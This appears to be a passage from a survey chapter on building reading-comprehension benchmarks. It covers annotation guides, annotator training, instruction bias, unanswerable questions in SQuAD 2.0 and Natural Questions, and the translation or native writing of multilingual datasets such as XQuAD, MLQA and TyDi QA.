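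One span is enough if the parts of the answer are next to each other. In an example from TyDi QA, the answer to "What are the types of matter?" is the phrase "solid, liquid, gas, and plasma".

Li and colleagues built their benchmark from about 6,700 questions in Natural Questions that already had several short answers. Three trained annotators checked each question and sorted the answers by how their parts relate to each other. The table shows the results for the 6,536 remaining questions and what would be lost if each answer had to be a single span.

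| How the parts relate | Share | Example | Lost with a single span |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts are needed | 82.6% | The countries on the Danube | Some of the parts, unless they are adjacent |
| The parts are different ways of giving the same answer | 4.5% | A video game takes place six months after one story and a year before another | Nothing essential |
| Each part is correct in its own context | 9.6% | Toyota stopped selling the Matrix in the United States in 2013 and in Canada in 2014 | The other context |
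| The question has two parts | 3.1% | When was the Battle of Dien Bien Phu, and what was the result? | Half of the answer |
| The parts share a word | 0.2% | "scheduled, fixed-route regional and commuter bus service" | Nothing, since the whole phrase is one span |

Four in five questions have two or three spans, but the maximum is 21. According to Li and colleagues, only about 2% of the answers in Natural Questions have several spans, so a single-span rule would affect few of its questions. The share would probably be higher in a benchmark about medicine or law, where people often ask for lists of symptoms or conditions.

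Answers with several spans are also harder to mark consistently. The three annotators changed the marked spans in 22% of the questions, rewrote 5.6% of the questions and rejected 3.1%. The original annotation for the Danube question listed only nine of the ten countries, and the missing one was probably Germany. In other cases the span boundaries were inconsistent, with "University of Melbourne" marked in one answer and "The University of Melbourne" in another. To avoid such inconsistencies, Li and colleagues wrote separate instructions for five kinds of answer (people, places, numbers, other names and descriptions), and the annotators worked through the questions one kind at a time.

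BioASQ, a competition for systems that answer biomedical questions, avoids the problem by separating the evidence from the answer. Malakasiotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *Tutorials and Guidelines*, had experts in the field write the questions and collect every snippet that helps answer them. The guide's example for one yes/no question about genes contains 27 snippets. Approximate snippet boundaries were enough, so the experts did not have to spend much time on them. They then typed what the guide calls an exact answer. For a question about one thing, this was its name with all its synonyms, such as "influenza" and "grippe". For a list question, they entered each item on a separate line. The experts also wrote what the guide calls an ideal answer, a paragraph that another specialist would find satisfactory.

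This works well for lists and synonyms, but it takes more work and requires experts who know the synonyms. The ideal answer is also free text, which is harder to score automatically than a span.

### Training the annotators

Annotators need training as well as a written guide if they are to apply it consistently. In TyDi QA, writing questions needed little training, but marking answers needed more, mainly because annotators had to learn what counts as a minimal answer. Clark and colleagues admitted only people who scored at least 90% on a training task, and repeated the task throughout the project because annotators can gradually drift from the definition without noticing.

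Riley and colleagues trained the annotators for TyDi QA-WANA in two steps. Annotators first read the instructions and took a multiple-choice quiz about 21 English examples. They had to score above 90%, and anyone who failed reread the instructions and tried again. After passing, annotators marked the answers to a few English examples, which the researchers reviewed and commented on. Each annotator received new examples until the researchers were satisfied. Annotators were paid for this time.

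Annotators who repeat a quiz can pass by remembering which answers were wrong, so the rounds with new examples are probably the better test. Training in English is another weakness. TyDi QA-WANA includes Hebrew, where "in the" can be part of the answer word, and English examples cannot teach an annotator what to do in that case. A few examples in each language would cover such cases, but the builders would then need reviewers who speak all of those languages.

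In HeQ, the same people wrote the questions and marked the answers, so Cohen and colleagues checked both skills. Candidates, all native Hebrew speakers, completed a trial task. The researchers judged whether the candidates had marked the right span, how many words their questions shared with the text, and how carefully they worked. Those who passed got personal feedback after each task. Annotators who improved got more work, and those who did not had to leave. Later, the researchers commented only on random samples from experienced annotators, which left more time for new ones.

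To make the comments consistent, the researchers graded questions on a four-level scale:

- A *rejected* question is unclear, contains errors or has some other serious fault.
- A *verified* question is acceptable but simple, or close to the wording of the text.
- A *good* question differs from the text in vocabulary or grammar.
- A *gold* question requires an inference. One example asks who scored the first goal in a cup final. The text mentions only that Hapoel, one of the teams, was leading 1–0 through a goal by Yona Stern, so the reader has to realise that this must have been the first.

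Cohen and colleagues report that most annotators wrote much better questions after several rounds of comments, but give no figures for the improvement. They reviewed 34% of the questions and rejected 6.36%, mostly from annotators they had disqualified.

Trial rounds also reveal faults in the guide. Malakasiotis and colleagues wrote the first version of BioASQ's guide after watching two biomedical experts search for information. They then asked each member of the expert team to use it for one question. The preliminary instructions were to aim for questions that retrieve 10 to 20 articles, and to colour essential snippets red and additional ones green. The final guide has a range of 10 to 60 articles and no colour coding.

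### How examples influence the questions

Examples make a guide easier to follow, but people who write questions may imitate them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this effect, which they call instruction bias, in 14 benchmarks. Most of these are for question answering, but they do not include SQuAD, Natural Questions or TyDi QA. Each task's instructions contained 8.4 examples on average. For each set of examples, the researchers found the most common pattern of at least two words, such as "how long did", grouped it with close variants, and counted how often the pattern occurred in the crowdworkers' questions.

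On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions and 60.5% of the collected data followed the dominant pattern. The table shows four of the benchmarks. Quoref tests whether a system can tell whom or what a word refers to, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time.

| Benchmark | Pattern | Examples in the instructions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | "How many" with a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns" | 70% | 62.5% |
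| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 60% |
| MC-TACO, questions on duration | "How long" with a verb such as "did" | 100% | 87.6% |
| MultiRC | "What" with a verb such as "is" or "did" | 14.3% | 41.5% |

These figures alone do not prove that the examples caused the pattern. "What is" and "What did" are common ways to begin an English question, so MultiRC's writers would probably have used them anyway. These openings were almost three times as common in the writers' questions as in the examples. Likewise, "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration.

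To test directly whether the examples in instructions shape the questions people write, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in the field to write questions from the instructions for MC-TACO and Quoref, with and without the examples. For MC-TACO's duration task, 68% of the questions followed the "how long" pattern when the instructions included examples, and 38% when they did not. For Quoref, the share of questions about names was 32% with examples and 8% without. The students also used more varied patterns without examples: ten instead of four for duration, and nine instead of five for Quoref. The experiment was very small, with ten students writing five questions per task, but the differences are large and in the same direction for both tasks. Because 38% of the duration questions followed the "how long" pattern even without examples, a good part of MC-TACO's pattern comes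 from the task itself.

Instruction bias can raise a benchmark's scores if systems learn the favoured pattern. Parmar and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, on all of Quoref's training questions. The larger of two versions had an F1 of 92.1 on test questions that followed the pattern and 81.1 on the others. The smaller version scored 86.7 and 73.1. Part of this gap may arise because questions that ask for a name are often easier than those that ask for a longer phrase. Across all the benchmarks they tested this way, the average gap was only 4 points for the smaller models and 1.4 for the larger ones.

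The effect was much stronger when the training questions all followed the pattern. A system built for DROP's arithmetic scored 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The system had therefore done poorly on the other questions because it had seen none like them, not because they were harder. Part of the improvement may come from the larger amount of training data.

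Adding more examples may not solve the problem. In five of the 14 benchmarks, crowdworkers used the dominant pattern more often than it appeared in the instructions, and most of those benchmarks had more examples than average. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of questions. Builders should also count word patterns during collection, while they can still change the instructions.

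Question writers and answer annotators need different guidance. Annotators should all mark answers the same way, so many similar examples help them. Question writers should produce varied questions, but similar examples make their questions more alike. TyDi QA treated the two groups differently in this way, giving its question writers little guidance and training its answer annotators repeatedly.

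### Which guides are public

Researchers who want to extend a benchmark, or find out why a system's answer counts as wrong, need to see its annotation guide. BioASQ's is public and includes the procedure, a worked example and the preliminary version from the pilot study. Li and colleagues published theirs with the MultiSpanQA data, and Cohen and colleagues released HeQ's user manual and annotation software. Clark and colleagues offered to share TyDi QA's protocol on request. The Natural Questions paper only summarizes the guide, leaving out details such as what to do with "to the lungs".

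Many builders publish less. Parmar and colleagues could compare 14 sets of instructions because an earlier team had collected them from the builders. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews benchmarks that test how well language models know a particular culture. Only one of the papers it discusses includes guidelines for annotators, and they are little more than a sentence long. These benchmarks are not extractive, but people also write their questions and need to know what to ask.

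For their benchmark of Portuguese culture, Branco and colleagues illustrated each rule with a good and a bad example. For the rule that a question must have only one possible answer, the good example is "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" and the bad one asks for the main form of public transport in large cities. Many of the bad examples are questions that annotators had submitted and reviewers had rejected. Other benchmark builders can easily do the same, since every trial round produces rejected questions.

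### A model guide for one question

The following guide is the author's own illustration and does not come from any benchmark. The bridge is invented.

Passage: "Work on the Alder Bridge began in 1902. The bridge opened to the public on 4 June 1905, and trams began to cross it in 1911. Since opening in 1905, it has closed for repairs only twice."

Question: "When did the Alder Bridge open?"

1. Read the question before the passage. Reject it if you cannot tell what the asker wants to know, if it asks for an opinion, or if it assumes something that is clearly false.
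2. Find the first sentence that fully answers the question. Use only the passage, even if you know the answer from elsewhere.
3. Mark the shortest span in that sentence that answers the question. Leave out words such as "on", "in" and "the" at the start of the span, unless they are part of a name.
4. If the answer is a date, include the day, month and year if the sentence gives them.
5. If the answer is a list, mark neighbouring items as one span and separated items as several spans.
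6. If no span answers the question, choose "yes", "no" or "no answer".

| Marked span | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "4 June 1905" | Accept | It is the complete date, with nothing added |
| "on 4 June 1905" | Shorten | Rule 3 excludes "on" |
| "1905" in the second sentence | Extend | Rule 4 requires the day and month |
| "1905" in the third sentence | Move | The second sentence answers the question first |
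| "1902" | Reject | Work on the bridge began in that year |
| "1911" | Reject | Trams began to use the bridge in that year, but it was already open |

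## Including questions that have no answer

In SQuAD 1.1, every paragraph is supposed to contain the answer, so a system never has to decide whether to answer. It can return the span that seems most closely related to the question without checking that the text supports it. Rajpurkar and colleagues raised this objection to their own benchmark in 2018, using a paragraph on American conservation law as an example. The paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. If asked for the treaty's name, a system should respond that the paragraph does not give it. A system that always has to return something will probably choose "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which is the right kind of name and appears in the same sentence as the treaty.

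### How SQuAD 2.0's writers worked

Unanswerable questions are useful only if a system cannot recognise them by some simple sign. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore set two requirements for SQuAD 2.0:

- **Relevance.** The question has to be about the subject of the paragraph. Otherwise a system could count shared words and abstain when there are few.
- **A plausible wrong answer.** If the question asks which company someone founded in 1992, the paragraph should mention some company. In an earlier dataset with automatically produced unanswerable questions, 65% had no such candidate, which made them easy to identify.

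Crowdworkers on the Daemo platform each worked on a whole SQuAD 1.1 article. They saw the existing, answerable questions as examples below each paragraph. For each one, they wrote up to five new questions that mentioned people, places or things in the paragraph but could not be answered from it. They then highlighted the phrase in the paragraph that looked like an answer to each new question.

The tutorial showed question writers how to turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one. Its sample paragraph gives the United Nations Development Programme's definition of decentralization, and the original question asks for that definition. The revised question asks what decentralization is "according to the local government". The paragraph mentions local government but attributes no definition to it, so the Development Programme's definition becomes the plausible wrong answer.

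Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended seven minutes per paragraph and paid $10.50 an hour, or about $1.23 per paragraph, compared with 60 cents for SQuAD 1.1. An article of 25 paragraphs took an estimated 3.2 hours, and workers who had trouble understanding the task tended to quit early. The researchers therefore discarded the questions of anyone who had written 25 or fewer on an article. They applied the same rule to the older, answerable questions, which removed fewer than 800 of the 87,599 in the training set.

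SQuAD 2.0 has 53,775 unanswerable questions. They make up a third of the training set but half of the development and test sets, because the researchers dropped every development and test article that had no unanswerable questions. This cut the test set from 46 articles to 28, so each now accounts for nearly 4% of the score on average. Because unanswerable questions are less common in the training set, a system can learn to abstain too rarely. To correct for this, the researchers had each system estimate the probability that a question had no answer, and used the development set to choose the probability above which it should abstain.

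### Kinds of unanswerable question

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the development set's unanswerable questions and sorted them by how they differ from the text.

| Kind | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap: a different name, number or date | The text gives a projection from the Third Assessment Report; the question asks about the fourth | 21% |
| Antonym | The text says that the extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread; the question asks whose extinction made it decline | 20% |
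| Mutual exclusion: the question conflicts with what the text says | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers; the question asks what it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Negation | The text says what hospital pharmacies outsource; the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Impossible condition | Troops left a city, fought a battle and returned; the question asks after which battle they left for good | 4% |
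| Other questions that the text leaves open | The text names the bacterium behind the Black Death; the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | 7% |

Half of the sample are swaps, antonyms and negations, which writers can produce by changing a word or two in an answerable question, as the tutorial taught them to do. The 7% that turned out to be answerable are mislabeled. Half of the development set is labeled unanswerable, so at this rate about 3.5% of all its labels would be wrong, and a perfect reader would score at most about 96.5.

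The error rate may be somewhat higher. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) examined 230 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and judged 10.9% of them answerable. Yatskar also compared them with 73 from QuAC, whose question writers could not see the text.

| Why the text does not answer the question | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| The question jumbles names from the text or invents them | 21.3% | 5.5% |
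| It assumes something that the text contradicts | 21.3% | 0% |
| It asks for the opposite of something in the text | 16.1% | 0% |
| It concerns something that the text mentions but is not mainly about | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| The text could easily have given the answer but does not | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| The question is answerable after all | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Most unanswerable questions in QuAC are reasonable but not covered by the text, such as a request for January's record high when the article is about temperature extremes. Many in SQuAD 2.0 resemble the questions of a confused reader, such as "Who didn't cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire?" Yatskar notes that people would be unlikely to ask some of them unless they already knew the text well.

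### Comparison with automatic methods

Crowdworkers are expensive, and two automatic ways to produce unanswerable questions already existed. The first pairs an existing SQuAD question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen for the words it shares with the question. The second uses a program to edit the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their antonyms. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three systems on each kind. Each test set had the same answerable questions and about as many unanswerable ones. The table gives F1 on the development set, where abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 100 and answering it scores 0.

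| System | Retrieved paragraphs | Edited by rules | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with an option to abstain | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocumentQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo, a pretrained language model | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best system scored 15 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 than on questions paired with retrieved paragraphs, and 22 points lower than on questions made by rules. The retrieved paragraphs were often not very relevant to the question, and the rules always made the same few kinds of change. Like the rules, SQuAD 2.0's writers swapped names and used antonyms, but they also used many other methods.

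On the test set, the best system scored 66.3, people scored 89.5, and a program that always abstains scored 48.9, so the best system was closer to that program than to people. The highlighted wrong answers worked as intended. When a system answered an unanswerable question, it gave exactly the highlighted phrase about half the time (49% to 55%, depending on the system). When people answered one, they gave that phrase 46% of the time.

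Training on these hard questions did not teach systems to abstain on unanswerable questions in general. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on simple questions about single sentences. In their example, the sentence is "John was born in New York." The unanswerable question "Where did John marry?" has a tempting wrong answer because the sentence names a place. "When was John born?" has no tempting answer because the sentence contains no date. BERT scored 78.4 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but only 20.8 on simple ones with a tempting answer and 28.5 on simple ones without.

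The second result is surprising, since questions with no plausible answer ought to be the easiest. It probably arises because SQuAD 2.0 requires every paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer, which leaves few training examples without one. BERT's score on the simple answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 to 62.4, so some of the loss comes from the change of text. When Sulem and colleagues first trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its scores rose to 46.4 on questions with a plausible wrong answer and 75.6 on those without one. A builder could also add some questions that have no plausible answer, even though they make the benchmark easier.

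### When the article happens not to contain the answer

When people write questions before seeing the text, some will have no answer in it, even if nobody set out to write unanswerable questions. In NewsQA the share was only 9.5%, probably because the writers had seen the article's summary points. Trischler and colleagues left these questions out of their experiments. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of NewsQA's supposedly unanswerable questions did have answers and that others, such as requests for a summary, were outside the scope of the task. At NewsQA's rate, collecting as many unanswerable questions as SQuAD 2.0 has would require about 566,000 questions in total.

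The share of questions with no answer is much higher when a search engine picks the article. In Natural Questions it is 51%, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues regard deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task. In TyDi QA, the share of questions for which no passage contains the answer ranges from 24% in Arabic to 76% in Kiswahili. The table shows the figures for TyDi QA-WANA.

| Language variety | No answer | Average article (thousand bytes) | F1, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
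|---|---|---|---|
| Tajik | 82.7% | 37 | 67.1 |
| Armenian | 76.7% | 119 | 73.6 |
| Algerian Arabic | 69.6% | 92 | 48.9 |
| Azerbaijani | 68.1% | 48 | 74.3 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 66.2% | 91 | 58.0 |
| Turkish | 51.4% | 36 | 58.4 |
| Jordanian Arabic | 50.7% | 114 | 56.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 49.2% | 131 | 58.6 |
| Hebrew | 48.8% | 75 | 52.7 |
| Farsi | 47.9% | 73 | 48.3 |

Riley and colleagues attribute the high shares of unanswerable questions mainly to small Wikipedias. With fewer articles to choose from, the search is more likely to return an irrelevant one, and shorter articles are less likely to contain the answer. The table only partly supports this. About half of the Turkish questions have answers, compared with only 23% of the Armenian ones, even though the Turkish articles are the shortest and the Armenian articles are much longer. The size of Wikipedia also can't explain why Algerian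 questions lack answers so much more often than Egyptian ones, since both rely on Arabic Wikipedia. The questions themselves or the annotators' strictness must also affect the shares.

A high share of unanswerable questions makes the scores hard to interpret. A program that always abstained would score about as much as that share, since abstaining correctly earns full marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below that level in Algerian, Iraqi, Armenian and Tajik. The comparison is rough, because the shares cover the whole dataset while the scores come from the development set, which has only 86 Tajik questions. Still, relative to always abstaining, an F1 of 67 in Tajik is a worse result than an F1 of 58 in Turkish.

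### Why these questions have no answer

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, studied 800 questions whose annotators had all agreed that the page had no answer. They took 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from five of TyDi QA's languages. They or native speakers then searched the web for each answer and recorded why the original annotators had not found one.

| Reason | Natural Questions | Bengali | Japanese | Korean | Russian | Telugu |
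|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page lacks a simple fact | 25% | 68% | 61% | 57% | 50% | 74% |
| The answer is an explanation that no single paragraph gives | 20% | 0% | 11% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| The answer combines several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 4% | 15% | 20% | 32% | 0% |
| The question is too vague or subjective | 38% | 4% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| The question assumes something false | 3% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
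| The annotators missed the answer | 8% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 4% | 12% |

(The published Telugu figures add up to 102%.)

In TyDi QA, questions lacked answers mainly because the search returned the wrong page. One Japanese question was how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died. The search returned an article about a Japanese voice actor, although Japanese Wikipedia has an article on Lombardi that gives the answer, 57. Of 200 missing answers that Asai and Choi traced, 110 were on another Wikipedia page, 44 were on other websites, and 46 were in tables or fact boxes that the builders had removed from the page. For Natural Questions, about three quarters of the missing answers were on websites outside Wikipedia.

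Badly formed queries are the largest group of unanswerable questions in Natural Questions. Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, checked 100 of the dataset's unanswerable questions and found that 20 were not questions, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour. Asai and Choi suggest that annotators correct such queries or ask for clarification instead of only rejecting them.

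Unanimous annotators can still be wrong, as the last row of the table shows. The error rate for Natural Questions, 8%, is close to the 7% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues judged answerable, so neither way of collecting unanswerable questions gives error-free labels. When Clark and colleagues had experts check a sample of TyDi QA's Finnish and Russian questions, 85% of the individual NULL labels were correct, and in the other 15% the annotator had missed an answer. Annotators missed answers in articles of under 1,000 words as well as in long ones, so article length is not the only cause.

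### Are written questions too easy to spot?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a system can identify questions written to be unanswerable "with little reasoning", whereas in Natural Questions it has to decide whether a paragraph contains all the evidence needed to answer a real question. The 2018 results don't support the first claim, since systems did badly on SQuAD 2.0 even after training on it. But systems improved quickly, and Asai and Choi measured how often later ones correctly predicted whether a question had an answer.

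| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| A model that sees only the question | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| A system that sees the question and the text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| Agreement between two annotators | not measured | 78.9% | 86.9% |

Asai and Choi conclude that SQuAD 2.0's writers succeeded in making their unanswerable questions look like answerable ones, because a model given only the question was worst at telling them apart there. However, on all three benchmarks the model was 12 to 14 points more accurate than always choosing the more common label, so the wording of a question is about equally useful for predicting whether it has an answer in each. In Natural Questions, the clues include phrases such as "which of the following", which come from a multiple-choice test, and requests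 for "top 10" lists, which a single paragraph rarely answers.

The results differ most when the system also sees the text. An accuracy of 94.1% is consistent with the view that written unanswerable questions are easy to spot, but it does not show that spotting them takes little reasoning. Written questions also have clearer labels, because a paragraph either names the 1937 treaty or does not, whereas a page may partly answer a search query. On Natural Questions, the system's 82.5% was already higher than the agreement between two annotators, so much of the remaining error reflected disagreement among people. TyDi QA left more room for improvement, as the system scored 7.5 points below the annotators.

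Natural unanswerable questions are still needed to estimate how a system will behave behind a search engine, where the wrong page often looks right. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life", a system in the study answered Billy Joel because the page was about his song "My Life". Questions written to be unanswerable are better for testing whether a system checks details, and builders can decide how many to include. KLUE-MRC's builders chose written questions, and French and Vietnamese benchmarks have also followed SQuAD 2.0's method, according to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023).

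### Results with recent language models

*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested recent models on 10,000 of SQuAD 2.0's development questions, half of them unanswerable. Without training on the dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 had an exact match of 85.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.7, close to the human score of 86.8 on the official test set. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 56.9 without such training and 90.9 with it. The score partly reflects familiarity with the dataset's conventions, including which questions count as unanswerable, since training on the dataset lets a small model outscore far stronger ones.

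Another model, GPT-6 Luna, also read the passage and judged the answers that did not match the reference, without seeing the labels. It accepted more than 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini had given to questions labeled unanswerable. Either the labels are wrong in those cases, or the judge wrongly accepted the same plausible answers as the models. If 7% of the 5,010 questions labeled unanswerable do have answers, that is about 350 questions. If a strong model abstained on nearly all the others, most of the questions it answered in this set would be mislabeled ones. People would have to reread the passages to settle how many labels are wrong.

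SQuAD 2.0 also tests only one reason to abstain. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, to cover questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or leave out essential information. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. They tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025. The models abstained nearly every time they should have on some datasets and almost never on others, and larger models did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often inventing the missing information.

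## Building the benchmark in another language

One way to build a benchmark in Finnish or Hindi is to translate an English one, as XQuAD did. *MLQA* (Lewis, Oğuz et al., 2019) instead used Wikipedia passages that already existed in several languages, and used translators only for the questions. TyDi QA, KorQuAD and TyDi QA-WANA translated nothing and had native speakers write new questions.

Translation is the most common method. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks for reading comprehension and other tasks, which together contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. Of the individual language versions of these datasets, 56% are translations from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% are partly adapted.

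| Benchmark | Languages | Questions per language | Passages | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 11, including English | 1,190 | Translated from SQuAD | Translated from SQuAD |
| MLQA | 7, including English | 5,029–6,006 (English: 12,738) | Existing Wikipedia text in each language | Translated from English |
| TyDi QA | 11, including English | 11,288–29,567 | Existing Wikipedia text in each language | Written in each language |
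| KorQuAD | Korean | 70,079 | Existing Wikipedia text | Written in Korean |
| TyDi QA-WANA | 10 varieties | 1,288–3,484 | Existing Wikipedia text | Written in each variety |

### Translating passages and questions

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, built XQuAD in four steps:

1. They drew five paragraphs at random from each of the 48 articles in SQuAD 1.1's development set, which gave them 240 paragraphs with 1,190 questions.
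2. For each question, they took the answer that SQuAD's annotators had marked most often and put symbols around it in the English paragraph.
3. Professional translators translated the paragraphs and questions into ten languages and kept the symbols around the corresponding words. An online program checked the format.
4. To keep the wording consistent, the researchers sent all the text from one article in the same batch. Translators had to spell names as the Wikipedia in their language does.

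Marking the answer with symbols before translation matters because the answer moves, and may change form, when the sentence around it is translated. *XLDA* (2019), a study of training on translated data, machine-translated SQuAD's questions, paragraphs and answers separately, then searched each translated paragraph for the translated answer. The search succeeded for 70% of the questions in Spanish, 69% in French and 65% in German, but only 45% in Russian, probably because Russian words change their endings with their role in the sentence. Lewis and colleagues put quotation marks around the answers before machine-translating SQuAD to make training data, and lost only about 5% of the questions.

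XQuAD's English paragraphs average 142 words and its questions 11.5, counting punctuation marks as words. Each language therefore required about 48,000 words of translation, or 40 per question.

Professional translators also make mistakes. One SQuAD question asks for a name other than "firebox" for the space where a steam engine burns its fuel, and the answer is "combustion chamber". The Spanish translation renders "firebox" as *chimenea* in the paragraph but as *cámara de combustión* ("combustion chamber") in the question. The Spanish question therefore asks for a name other than *cámara de combustión*, which is still the reference answer. A system that answered the question as written would give *chimenea* and score 0.

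### Matching passages and translating only the questions

Lewis and colleagues wanted passages that read naturally and did not need translating, so they used a program that compares sentences across languages to find Wikipedia sentences with the same meaning in articles on the same subject. It found 5.4 million matches between English and German. Requiring a match in Spanish as well left 1.1 million, and requiring one in all seven languages left only 1,340, many of which were the opening sentence of an article. The researchers therefore used sentences with matches in English and any three of the other languages, which gave them 385,396.

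English-speaking crowdworkers then saw one of these sentences inside its paragraph and wrote a question whose answer was in that sentence. Two more workers answered each question. The researchers discarded a question if these workers found it unanswerable, if more than half of its words were copied from the sentence, or if the workers' answers hardly overlapped. In a check of the discarded questions, 8% were good, difficult ones.

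Finally, professional translators translated each question and marked its answer in the matching passage. They saw the English answer, which helped them mark a similar amount of detail. From the passage, they saw only the matching sentence and the sentences on either side of it. They found no answer for between 6.6% (Vietnamese) and 21.9% (German) of the questions, usually because the English sentence and its match did not correspond exactly. Lewis and colleagues left these questions out.

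An MLQA question has about eight words in English, so this method needs roughly a fifth as much translation per question as XQuAD's. It also lets a builder pair a question in one language with a passage in another, as when someone asks in Hindi about something that only an Arabic article explains. XLM, a multilingual model of the time, scored 8.2 F1 points lower on average when the languages differed.

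Lewis and colleagues note that volunteers often translate Wikipedia articles from English, occasionally starting from a machine translation, so the passages are not always independent of English. Clark and colleagues add that choosing passages with a language model may favour systems that resemble that model or were trained on the same translated text.

### Writing new questions in each language

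TyDi QA repeats its whole procedure in each language, from the opening lines that prompt a question to the marked answer. Lim and colleagues built KorQuAD by following SQuAD's method in Korean. They had three workers write up to three questions each for every passage, so that the wording would vary. They also encouraged workers to use both casual and respectful forms. Korean marks this difference in its grammar, so a translator working from English would have to guess which form to use.

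This is the most expensive method, because it requires question writers, answer annotators and reviewers for every language, and many of the questions have no answer in the article. Clark and colleagues could not afford a large pool of annotators in 11 languages, so each development and test question has only three annotations.

*XNLI* (2018), a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, gives three reasons for translating data instead of collecting it separately in each language. Translation keeps the data as similar as possible across languages, whereas speakers of different languages may interpret the same instructions differently. It also lets the builders rely on one group of workers they already trust and pair a sentence in one language with a sentence in another.

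Similar data makes it easier to compare languages. After training on SQuAD's English questions, XLM-R, a successor to XLM, had an F1 of 82.7 on XQuAD in Spanish and 71.9 in Chinese. The questions are the same in both languages, so the gap must come from the language, the translation or the scoring. MLQA allows a slightly weaker comparison, because its questions match but the paragraphs around the answers differ in length.

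Clark and colleagues say that TyDi QA's scores can't be compared across languages, because each language has its own questions, Wikipedia and annotators. Riley and colleagues likewise advise users of TyDi QA-WANA to compare different models on the same language variety. A builder who wants to know in which language a system is weakest needs translated or matched questions. Questions written from scratch in Telugu are better for finding out which system will serve Telugu speakers best.

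### What translation changes

Clark and colleagues object to translation because translated text differs from text that people write in their own language. Translators tend to keep the word order of the original, even in languages such as Czech that allow many orders, and they often write more formally. Linguists call this kind of language "translationese". A translated benchmark also keeps the topics of its English source. One Bengali question in TyDi QA asks about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that an English collection is unlikely to mention. Speakers of different languages may also differ in what they leave unsaid in a question. Clark and colleagues expect these effects to make a translated benchmark more like English, and therefore too easy for systems trained on English.

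Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found that translation can also make a benchmark too hard. Their main experiments used XNLI, whose translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, so a word in both English sentences may become two different words. Systems trained on English treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. XLM-R predicted this relation for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones, although it holds for a third of the pairs in every language.

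The researchers then trained XLM-R on English sentences that had been machine-translated into Finnish and back. The number of examples stayed the same, but the two sentences of a pair probably shared fewer words, as in the translated test. Average accuracy on XNLI rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. To check whether this was a general improvement, the researchers had native Spanish speakers write 2,490 new pairs and paid translators to put them into English. The new training raised accuracy on the English translation from 77.5% to 78.8% but barely changed it on the Spanish original (81.0% and 80.8%). The gain therefore appears only on translated text, and XNLI makes systems trained on English look worse in other languages than they are.

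The same training had much less effect on question answering. On MLQA, it raised F1 by about half a point when the researchers machine-translated the test questions and passages into English, and made no clear difference when they kept the original languages. On XQuAD, F1 was 79.0 with the original training data and between 78.7 and 79.5 with the translated versions. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre think the effect was small because XQuAD's translators worked on the question and passage together, and MLQA's translators saw the sentence containing the answer. This keeps the wording consistent, although it may have added to XQuAD's high lexical overlap. The experiment also doesn't test for English topics or formal wording, since every question in both benchmarks was first written in English.

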